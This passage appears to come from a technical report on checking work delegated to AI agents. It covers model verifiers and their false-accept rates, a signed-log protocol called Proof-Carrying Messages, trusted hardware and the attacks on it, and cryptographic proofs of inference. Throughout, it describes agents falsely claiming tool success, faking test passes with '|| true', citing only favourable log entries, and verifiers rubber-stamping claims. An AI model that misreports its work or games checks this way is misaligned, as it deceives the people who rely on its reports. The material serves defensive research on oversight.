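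The researchers measured the verifiers by putting three models into the three roles in all 27 combinations. Each combination attempted each of 25 tasks three times, which makes 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of them, the Verifier returned a verdict that the researchers could compare with the grader's.

| Verifier's model | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
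| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

Gemini-3 Flash accepted 77% of the bad work and 81% of the good work, so its approval was almost no evidence that the work was good. Across all three models, 57% of the accepted submissions were bad, and 63% of the verdicts were right. A verifier that rejected everything would have been right 72% of the time. None of the three was its maker's strongest model, and stronger ones may well do better.

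Other studies have also found that model verifiers lean towards accepting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, cites a model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But the review also cites a specialised verifier that leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. The researchers in that test made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, which may have made the errors easier to spot.

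The other 942 TeamBench runs ended without a usable verdict, because the software failed, time ran out or the Verifier never finished its turn. If all 942 are counted as bad work that the Verifier rejected, the false-accept rate falls to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). For a delegator that rejects work when it receives no verdict, this rate may be closer to the real risk of using bad work. It is a poor measure of the Verifier's judgement, though, because crashes also lower it. If missing verdicts are instead counted as Verifier failures, the Verifier failed in 66.5% of all runs, by giving either a wrong verdict or none.

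The grader can also be wrong. The SWE-bench studies found that tests sometimes reject correct work, and a Verifier that accepted such work would be wrongly charged with a false accept. The researchers therefore audited the tasks, mainly by confirming that some known solution passes the grader and that the grader distinguishes between models. The false-accept rate was 38.7% on the tasks that passed the audit. Faulty grading may explain some of the false accepts, but probably not most of them.

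The 384 false accepts showed three recurring patterns:

- The Verifier approved the work without looking at the evidence. This was most common with Claude Haiku 4.5.
- The Verifier repeated the Executor's claim to have finished, without comparing it with the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash.
- The Verifier tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

Access rules reduce the rewriting. In a separate experiment, Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only their instructions forbade it, and 72 times when permissions prevented it. The teams completed about the same share of tasks either way (42.7% and 40.5%), so completion rates alone would not have shown the difference.

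Surprisingly, on 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score (the share of the grader's checks that the work passes) by 5.5 points. Unlike a verifier that only issues verdicts, this one could make the work worse, because it could send comments back to the Executor. On a bug in Django, a software toolkit for websites, it asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke a working test while adding it. The comments could also help. On a project in three programming languages, the Verifier rejected two faulty attempts, and the team finished with a full score.

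This result may not generalise far, because Gemini-3 Flash was the least discriminating of the three verifiers. TeamBench also ran 13 models on 90 tasks with and without a Verifier. Seven models completed more tasks with the Verifier, five completed fewer, and one completed the same number.

In 11 sessions, human volunteers took all three roles, and the verifiers approved all 11 submissions. The grader passed none of them in full, although it could not reproduce one test exactly and may have been too harsh. The median submission met 83% of the checks. People did not do obviously better than models, though 11 sessions are too few to compare the two. The results give no reason to assume that a human reviewer will be strict.

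### A verifier that could only block

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026) seems much more encouraging. It examined *harnesses*, the software around a model that organises its planning, tools and checks. The agents in the study handled simulated customer service for a shop, talking to a customer and changing orders, returns and refunds in a database. A hidden program determined whether each episode had ended correctly. A verifier then read the end of the conversation and could reject the episode.

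The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid retail episodes (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), for less than one extra cent per episode. The share of all episodes that ended wrongly but passed as complete fell from 57% to 21%. In a smaller test with an airline, the verifier again rejected 61% of invalid episodes (25 of 41), but also 7 of 17 correct ones.

The verifier had very little to go on. It used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. TeamBench's Verifier could read the full requirements, all the files and the test logs. Three other differences probably account for the better impression:

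- *Power over the work.* The retail verifier acted only after the episode was over and could not ask for changes, so it had no way to spoil good work.
- *Type of task.* The last few messages to a customer may well show that something is unfinished, whereas a software bug can be in any file.
- *Strictness.* The retail verifier rejected more good work than the TeamBench average. It still missed 54 of the 137 invalid episodes, or 39%, which is slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Mini did in TeamBench.

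The verifier's benefit also varied greatly between models. Compared with runs without a verifier, the share of wrongly completed episodes fell by about 6 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and by 100 points for a Claude model, though the Claude figure comes from only ten pairs of runs.

Two features of this design would be risky in a real delegation. The system counted an episode as rejected only if the verifier's answer contained the word "INCOMPLETE", so a garbled answer let the result through. The verdict also came after the agent had acted, so a rejection would not reverse a refund already made on the wrong order.

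### How much of the accepted work is bad

The earlier comparison of careful and careless workers follows a general formula. Let *g* be the share of submissions that are good, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate. The share of accepted work that is bad is then

$$\frac{(1-g)\,a}{(1-g)\,a + g\,(1-r)}$$

The numerator is the bad work that gets through, and the denominator is everything that gets through. TeamBench's rates are *a* = 0.494 and *r* = 0.066. If a quarter of the submissions are good, the formula gives

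$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.494}{0.75 \times 0.494 + 0.25 \times 0.934} = \frac{0.3705}{0.6040} \approx 61\%$$

If nine tenths are good, the same verifier leaves

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.494}{0.10 \times 0.494 + 0.90 \times 0.934} = \frac{0.0494}{0.8900} \approx 6\%$$

Without a verifier, the bad shares would be 75% and 10%, so the choice of worker affects the result far more than this verifier does. If only a quarter of submissions are good, A would need a verifier with a false-accept rate of about 1.6% to cut the bad share to 5%, assuming it rejects no more good work than this one does.

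With the retail verifier's rates, the formula gives 59% and 5%. At the same mix of good and bad work, A would end up with almost the same share of bad results with either verifier, even though one study's results seem to discourage using model verifiers and the other's seem to support it. This assumes that the rates would carry over to other tasks, which they may not.

Lu and colleagues use the same reasoning to define *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy improves if A asks for new answers until the verifier accepts one. At TeamBench's rates, the gain is about 14 percentage points when a quarter of submissions are good and about 4 when nine tenths are. The gain matters even more if the accepted work goes to further agents, because errors can accumulate.

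### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Careful design can make model verifiers considerably better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which checks agents that operate websites through the screen, for example to find a product or book a flight. The record of such a task consists of the agent's actions and dozens of screenshots, and only one screenshot may show the decisive detail.

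The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and its criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. Model-written rubrics also added requirements nobody had asked for. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an old rubric required the ticket price and several links. The work scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but it passed with 5 out of 6 under a new rubric without the invented criteria. The new rubrics also use independent criteria, so the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake.

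Next, the verifier selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and statements alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one case, an agent reported a 6.2% improvement when the page on its screen showed 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart when the user only wanted a comparison.

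Finally, the verifier gives one score for process and another for outcome. An agent that did everything right but could not get past a login page gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. A needs the outcome score to decide whether to accept the result. The process score helps it decide whether to try the same worker again.

The researchers measured agreement with people using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Over 32 experiments, kappa for the outcome rose from near 0 to about 0.7. The researchers roughly estimate that better rubrics accounted for half of the gain. The table compares the final design with two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 recorded tasks.

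| Design | Model | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

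A stronger model made the two older designs stricter but not much more accurate, and WebJudge's kappa fell. Both the design and the model contribute to the new verifier's advantage, although Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the design alone. With GPT-4o in both, the new design's kappa is 0.22 higher than WebVoyager's, but the new design still accepts 36% of failed tasks. Its false-accept rate came close to zero only when it used the stronger model.

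The 1% is probably optimistic, because the researchers developed the verifier on the same 140 tasks. On another 106 tasks, which outside annotators labelled, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. At these rates, if a quarter of submissions were good, 26% of the accepted results would be bad. That is far below the 61% that TeamBench's rates would give, though the tasks are different.

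The paper also reports that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. For the 106 tasks, the verifier's kappa with those labels was 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the labels annotators gave beforehand. Kappa between the annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. After seeing the verdict, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected annotators' oversights. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 and missed a cheaper one in the list on its screen. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the figures don't show how many changes were of each kind.

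The design is also expensive to run. A typical task with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, whereas the retail verifier made one. The design also rejects almost a third of good work, which adds the cost of repeats and appeals.

### Mistakes that worker and verifier share

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

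Suppose A's verifier answers each question itself, accepts B's answer if the two match, and also misses 20% of the questions B misses. If it chose at random among three wrong options on those questions, it would accept 6.7% of B's errors (0.20 × 1/3). If it instead chose the same wrong answer as B 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would accept 12% (0.20 × 0.60). The 20% is probably too low, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. At 50%, with the same 60% agreement, the verifier would accept 30% of B's errors.

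Models from the same company shared more errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. It marked the stronger models' correct answers as wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

Newer judges have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the overlap remained with each vendor's more expensive versions. Passing difficult cases from one kind of judge to the other therefore helped little.

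Lu and colleagues found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the worker's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. One likely reason self-checking helped so little is that strong models already check their work as they go, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. The retail verifier might have done better if it had used a different model from the agent, but Zhang, Xu and Chen did not test this.

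### Favouring a model's own output

A judge may also be more lenient towards text that it wrote itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. For every criterion an output failed, they recorded whether the judge wrongly marked it as met. They then divided each judge's error rate on its own output by its error rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

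On the programming tasks, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 made so few errors on other models' code that even a modest error rate on its own code gives a high ratio. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the instruction-following tasks, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

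Part of this apparent favouring may come from repeated misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code will probably misunderstand it again when it judges code, whoever wrote it. The ratio doesn't separate this effect from a preference for familiar text. Either way, A is better off choosing a verifier from a different model family than the worker's.

Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote among judges from five model families. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced the bias without eliminating it. The judges' accuracy helped more than their variety, so a weak judge is not worth adding just for variety.

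### Confident accounts and good reputations

Workers usually return results with their own account of them, and models often prefer a confident-sounding answer even when it is wrong, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. In TeamBench, for example, some Verifiers repeated the Executor's claim to have finished.

TeamBench also found that seeing someone else's verdict strongly influences a judge. When three models assessed 285 runs and could see the grader's verdict, their agreement was 0.74 on a version of kappa for three judges, which looks solid. When they repeated the assessment without seeing the verdict, it fell to 0.07, so the models had mostly been agreeing with the grader. A panel of judges that can read each other's verdicts, or the worker's own assessment, may therefore look unanimous without having checked anything.

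A worker's apparent identity can have the same effect. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that when another agent had contradicted a risky response, delegating agents still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. It also found that hiding the workers' identities was the most consistent of three remedies. Several studies in *Checking the Checkers* show that the text under review can also mislead a model verifier into accepting bad work.

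A can reduce this influence by giving the verifier only the task, the criteria, the result and the evidence, and leaving out B's name, its claim to have finished and its assessment of its own work. A should also require the verifier to cite the evidence for each criterion, so that A can reject an approval that cites none.

### Measuring a verifier before relying on it

The false-accept rates above range from 1% to 77%, so A cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own verifier. Kim, Garg and colleagues advise measuring the error rates separately for each pairing of judge and model, against answers known to be correct. A could test its verifier on 50 reports known to be bad. Even if the verifier rejected them all, its actual false-accept rate could be as high as 6%. The bad reports should be real failures by A's workers, because deliberately inserted mistakes may be easier to find.

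The transport report has no known answers to measure against. People would have to decide which earlier reports were good, and they would not always agree. Even on much simpler tasks, two of Microsoft's outside annotators agreed on the outcome only about 80% of the time before they saw the verifier's opinion.

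## Checking records of how the work was done

If nobody can check the transport report directly, A may still learn something from how B produced it. Suppose B says that it opened all the fuel invoices, that its calculation program passed its tests, and that an accountant at its company approved the conclusions. If true, these claims would make the report more credible, but A has only B's word for them, and a signature would confirm only that B made them.

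B may report false results without trying to deceive anyone. Ghosh points out that B may be following instructions hidden in a web page, and that language models sometimes report that a tool call succeeded when it failed. If A accepts a false report and passes it on, every later agent builds on it.

A therefore needs an *attestation*, a signed statement that something happened, from an identifiable party other than B. In October 2026 Ghosh proposed a protocol for this, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM). The name comes from proof-carrying code, but the "proof" here is a signed record of an event, not a mathematical derivation, so it is only as trustworthy as the party that wrote it.

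### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

PCM adds a service called the *attesting signer*, which runs under a different user account or on a different machine from the agent. Only this service holds the signing keys. A message from B to A then takes five steps.

1. *Permission.* Before B uses a tool, it asks the signer, which allows the call, allows it with a flag, refuses it or puts it to a person. The signer records the decision and any answer from the person.
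2. *Execution.* For calls that matter, a separate program called an *executor* runs the tool and reports the result to the signer over its own connection. B can also run a tool itself and report the result, but the signer marks that entry as B's own report.
3. *Logging.* The signer appends each entry to a log that B cannot write to.
4. *Sending.* B composes its message, lists its claims and attaches the log entries that support each one. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, then signs the whole message, but only under B's own identity.
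5. *Checking.* A checks the signature, the entries and their fit with the claims. It contacts nobody, because it already has the signer's public key.

A also has to check that the entries are in the log without downloading all of it. The signer builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It signs that final hash together with the number of entries. For each entry A checks, B supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and A recomputes the final hash and compares it with the signed one. A change to any entry would change the final hash. In a log with a million entries, B has to supply only 20 hashes for each entry checked.

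B can keep much of its work private because the log stores only a keyed hash of each tool call's details. B reveals the details only of the calls that a claim depends on.

### Proven, unproven and failed

A gives every claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* if an entry written by someone other than B establishes exactly the claimed event. It is *unproven* if B attached no evidence, if the only evidence is B's own report, or if the entry shows less than B claims, such as an attempt to contact a server when B claims to have reached it. It is *failed* if the claim is malformed, if the evidence does not pass verification, or if no entry supports it. One failed claim is enough for A to reject the message. If no claim failed but some are unproven, A may read the unproven claims as testimony but should not act on them as fact.

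B's own report is never proven, even when it is in the log with a valid signature, because the log can contain false entries as well as true ones. If B tells the signer that its tests passed, the entry proves only that B reported this at a certain time, which A already knew from B's message. The signer therefore uses the connection a result arrived on to identify who reported it, and records this in a field B cannot set. B cannot change that field by writing "reported by the executor" into its own result. Standards for software supply chains have a similar rule that the platform that builds a program, rather than the build's own steps, documents the build.

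An entry from the executor may be true and still not support the claim that B attaches to it. In many command languages, adding "|| true" to a test command makes it report success even when the tests fail, so the executor can accurately record a success for failed tests. PCM therefore accepts only a single plain command that starts with one of 42 listed test programs.

Approvals posed a similar problem. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could ask a person to approve a harmless file read named "refund-81-approved" and then cite that approval for a refund. An early draft of PCM accepted this. The current version requires three linked entries: the person's approval, the request it answered, and the signer's record of what the agent was asking to do. A later draft still let an approval for a $5 refund support a request for $50, until Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the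 request in the message.

The first version of PCM has only four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a given server, and that it wrote a given file. B could use this version to prove that it wrote the file containing the list, or that its matching program passed its tests, but not that it compared all 2,000 invoices.

### The benchmark

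Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, in which programs executed tests, fetched web pages and wrote files, and people answered requests for approval. Of these, 712 were false. Some cited events that never happened, and others contained edited log entries, entries from another agent's run, expired permissions or repeats of old messages. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened, without using any verifier's verdict.

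PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, a false-accept rate of 1.4%. All 10 cited real events that later changes had undone. In five cases, a set of tests had passed, but the code then changed and the tests failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file and later overwritten it. Two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages, and each took about a millisecond per message.

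Of 83 honest messages in normal form, PCM accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. In both rejected messages, the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a server, but the server had returned "not found" and the executor had logged an error. Of 35 true messages with unusual spellings of an address, a number or a file path, PCM accepted only 5 and rejected 18. PCM is strict about these spellings because an earlier version accepted a claim about the server 87.0.0.1 when the computer had contacted 127.0.0.1. Two programs had read the address "0127.0.0.1" differently.

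For comparison, Ghosh worked out how many of the same false messages a receiver would accept under other protocols.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
| uAgents: a signed envelope and its addressee | 702 |
| RFC 9421: signed web requests, with a check for repeats | 682 |
| SCITT: receipts from a public log | 550 |
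| Verifiable Intent: Mastercard's signed purchase mandates | 509 |
| AP2: signed purchase mandates | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The signature checks do badly because a lying agent signs its own false messages. SCITT can confirm that a record is in a log but has no rule for checking whether the record supports the claim, so it accepts a true record cited for a false claim. AP2 and Verifiable Intent cover who authorised a purchase, so they could not catch the 450 false messages about tests, servers and files. For those messages, the table compares protocols with different purposes. Ghosh also modelled these six protocols from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results, rather than running their software.

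Ghosh designed PCM, wrote its main software and built the benchmark. In a first round of testing, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh then corrected the protocol and tested it again on a larger set that included most of the same messages, so the 1.4% comes partly from cases that had shaped the design. The false messages are also only those Ghosh thought of, and a hostile worker would look for others. PCM's advantage over signatures alone is still credible because it follows from who writes the records. The exact rate is much less certain, but the published code and data would let somebody else measure it.

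### Protected hardware

With PCM, A has to trust the signer instead of B, because whoever holds the signer's key can forge any entry, approval or message. In the invoice case, B's company would most likely run the signer. PCM would then protect A if an attacker took over B or if B's model invented a result, but not if the company itself was dishonest.

Hardware can narrow that gap. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of the program and encrypts its memory. On request, the processor signs a report containing the hash and a random number A has just chosen. The signing key carries a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. A checks the certificate and the random number, then compares the hash with that of the program it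 expects. This is useful only if A, or someone A trusts, has already examined the program.

B's company could run either the signer or the language model itself in such an environment. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a design for running the model this way, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read a customer's data.

Protected hardware can run a model with little loss of speed, without proving each step of the computation. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They also ran models with up to 70 billion parameters on protected CPUs. For the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% in well-configured systems and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad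 and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in the lower figure.

The security of these environments is less reassuring. In 2026 researchers forged hardware reports on the two main types of server processor:

- *Intel.* De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small, cheap circuit board that a person can fit between a processor and its memory within minutes. It silently discards some of the data that the processor tries to store. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, because the encryption keeps memory secret without showing whether it is current. The researchers used this to forge reports from Intel's TDX system.
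- *AMD.* XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP system that needs no access to the hardware. Software that controls the server redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device of the attacker's choosing, which leaves critical protections switched off. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports.

Both attacks are easiest for the machine's operator, which is the party that A wanted protection from. If B's company owns the server, the server's report is fairly good evidence that no outside attacker tampered with the work, but weaker evidence that the company didn't.

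Even a genuine report may come from a different machine than the one A is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack, studied by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which A verifies a report from a proper server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

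### Why running the model again is a poor check

A may care most about which language model did the work. B's company could advertise a large model but run a cheaper one, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. This happens, by accident or design. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies offering the model Kimi K2, in which some were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

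Even if A has the model too, it can't reliably check the work by running the model on the same input and comparing the outputs, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word).

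The differences come from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the order of its additions depends on how many requests it is processing at that moment. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduling and storage software can change the results, so making the graphics chip's calculations repeatable is not enough.

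Such errors rarely change a token, and they do so mostly when two candidates are almost tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, and *LLM-42* (2026) observes that most of the divergence between two runs comes after the first token that differs. A would therefore reject honest work if it required an exact match, but accepting any similar text would let B substitute another model.

Providers can make the output repeatable with some extra computation. *MarginGate* (2026) recomputes only the steps where the top candidate tokens are close. Recomputing about 19% of steps for one model and 15% for another was enough to give identical outputs. The method applies only when the model always picks the most likely token.

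Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure them. Many systems choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a *seed*. If A and B agree on the seed, both use the same noise. A then feeds B's finished text through its own copy of the model and computes, for each token,

$$\delta = (\ell_{v} + T g_{v}) - (\ell_{b} + T g_{b})$$

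where *v* is the token that A would have chosen, *b* is the token in B's text, *ℓ* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is a setting that controls how much the noise counts. If the tokens match, *δ* is zero. If they differ because of rounding, it is usually small. A averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with values from runs known to be honest.

A judges each token in the context of B's own earlier tokens, so one mismatch does not disrupt the checks on later tokens. Reading a finished text is also often three to five times faster than generating it. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a full-precision model and one whose numbers had been cut to 4 bits. A slightly changed *T* was harder to detect when A and B used different graphics chips. The method is suited to catching a worker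 that cuts corners throughout, but it may well miss a single altered word in a long report, since one token rarely provides enough information for a reliable decision.

In another approach, the worker sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, works across different graphics chips, and lets the verifier finish much faster than the original run. Karvonen and colleagues identify a serious gap in such methods. The worker could write any text, run the promised model over it, and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match perfectly even though the model didn't write the text.

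### Proofs that a model produced an output

All these comparisons require access to the model, which a company with a secret model won't give. A cryptographic proof removes that requirement, and A doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer either. This approach applies verifiable computing to language models. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that define the model) without listing them. For a prompt *x* and a seed *r*, the provider then returns an output *y* and a proof that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the committed weights and *F* is the exact procedure that generates text from these inputs. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about the weights except that this equation holds.

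Rounding is a problem here too, because a proof needs a procedure with exactly one correct result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding decision. The provider runs this version and commits to its intermediate values. The proof then works backwards through the model's layers, much like the 2008 scheme of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, but it takes its random questions from hashes of the proof so far. This means A does not have to take part. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number just above two billion, like a clock at twelve, so a false equation could pass as true. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on the size of every value.

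Such proofs have become much faster. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still called them impractical. They cited a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the 2024 system zkLLM, which took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. They noted that at zkLLM's rate, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, which later systems avoid.

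A year later, three new systems appeared within weeks of each other. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, and Solberg gives detailed figures for both FlashProve and Sable. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the output of models as companies normally run them, without converting them first.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
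|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | 401 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Proving time | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 450 s for one proof |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not yet fully proved |
| Covers | One token by default | The whole reply | A single reply |

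Producing Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing. A needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check it. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Both systems need powerful graphics chips. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on ordinary processors took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version with under a billion parameters.

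A few cents and a minute or two would be acceptable for one transport report, but hardly for every step of an agent that calls its model hundreds of times. Sable's proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open models and for auditors.

Converting the model to whole numbers also changes its output. In Solberg's tests, the converted 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the converted version, so a company that advertises the original's scores has to report this difference too.

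Checking can be much faster when a weaker guarantee is enough. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's internal values but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the output of the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, the check samples only one path, so it could miss a small, targeted change elsewhere in the network.

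### Proof of execution and proof of correctness

As with verifiable computing in general, a valid proof that a model produced an output doesn't rule out mistakes by the model. Protected hardware has the same limit, since a model in a trusted execution environment is no less likely to misread documents or follow hidden instructions.

How much A learns from such evidence depends on what it knows about the program. If A has already tested a short program for currency conversion, proof that B ran it on the right amounts is nearly as good as redoing the conversions. If the program is a language model, A learns that the answer is as reliable as that model usually is on such tasks. In PCM, a proven test claim means that a certain command ran and reported success. Some test programs report success even when their settings select no tests, so Ghosh requires receivers to check the command against a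 list of commands they accept.

The evidence can also leave things out. B decides which log entries to send, so if its tests failed four times and then passed once without any change to the code, it can cite only the success. PCM cannot prove that B did not do something, such as send the invoices to an outsider. B can be selective with proofs of model output too, because it normally writes the prompts for its own model. It could rephrase a question until it got a convenient answer and then prove only that one. Sable uses a seed that the client helps determine, which stops B from sampling again with the same prompt but not from changing the prompt. With FlashProve, a reply that B has cut short passes as a valid shorter reply, so if the report's last paragraph contained the warnings, A would not know that they were missing.

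Finally, the facts may have changed since the event. This caused all 10 of PCM's false accepts, and Ghosh suggests several remedies. A can refuse evidence whose oldest entry is above a certain age, since B could always add a newer one. If A knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any earlier test result. For a file, A can hash the copy it received and compare the result with the hash in the log. A match rules out any later change to that copy.

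Ghosh has designed a stronger check for a later version of PCM. The signer would add to each message a pointer to the latest entry in B's run, and B would have to send every entry from the cited event up to that point. Each entry would contain a hash of the one before, so B could not leave out a later failure. Each extra entry would add about 1 KB to the message. The executor would also record the exact version of the code it tested.

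B's log covers only B's own run. If a warehouse clerk corrected a delivery record an hour after B read it, the log would not show the correction. But A has access to the delivery records, so it can require B to include a hash of each record it used. Before acting on an alleged overcharge, A can then check that the current record still matches its hash.

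## Checking whom an agent acts for and what it was allowed to do

Even a correct result with complete records is unacceptable if nobody authorised the action. Suppose the retailer also uses A to approve customer refunds, and A delegates refunds of up to $50 to B. If a customer returns goods worth $120 and B requests a $120 refund, the amount is correct but exceeds B's limit.

A verifier has to answer four separate questions about such a request:

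- *Which agent is this?* The verifier can send a random number and check that the agent signs it with B's key.
- *Who is its principal?* A certificate can link B's key to the company that runs B.
- *What did the principal allow?* A mandate states this. When B spends the retailer's money, the permission has to come from the retailer, whatever B's own company allows.
- *Does this action serve what the principal meant?* No signature can answer this, so somebody has to judge.

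In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, names three requirements for purchases by agents. Each agent must have a provable identity, a person must set limits on each transaction, and that person must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time. These requirements do not address the fourth question.

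### A mandate from issue to check

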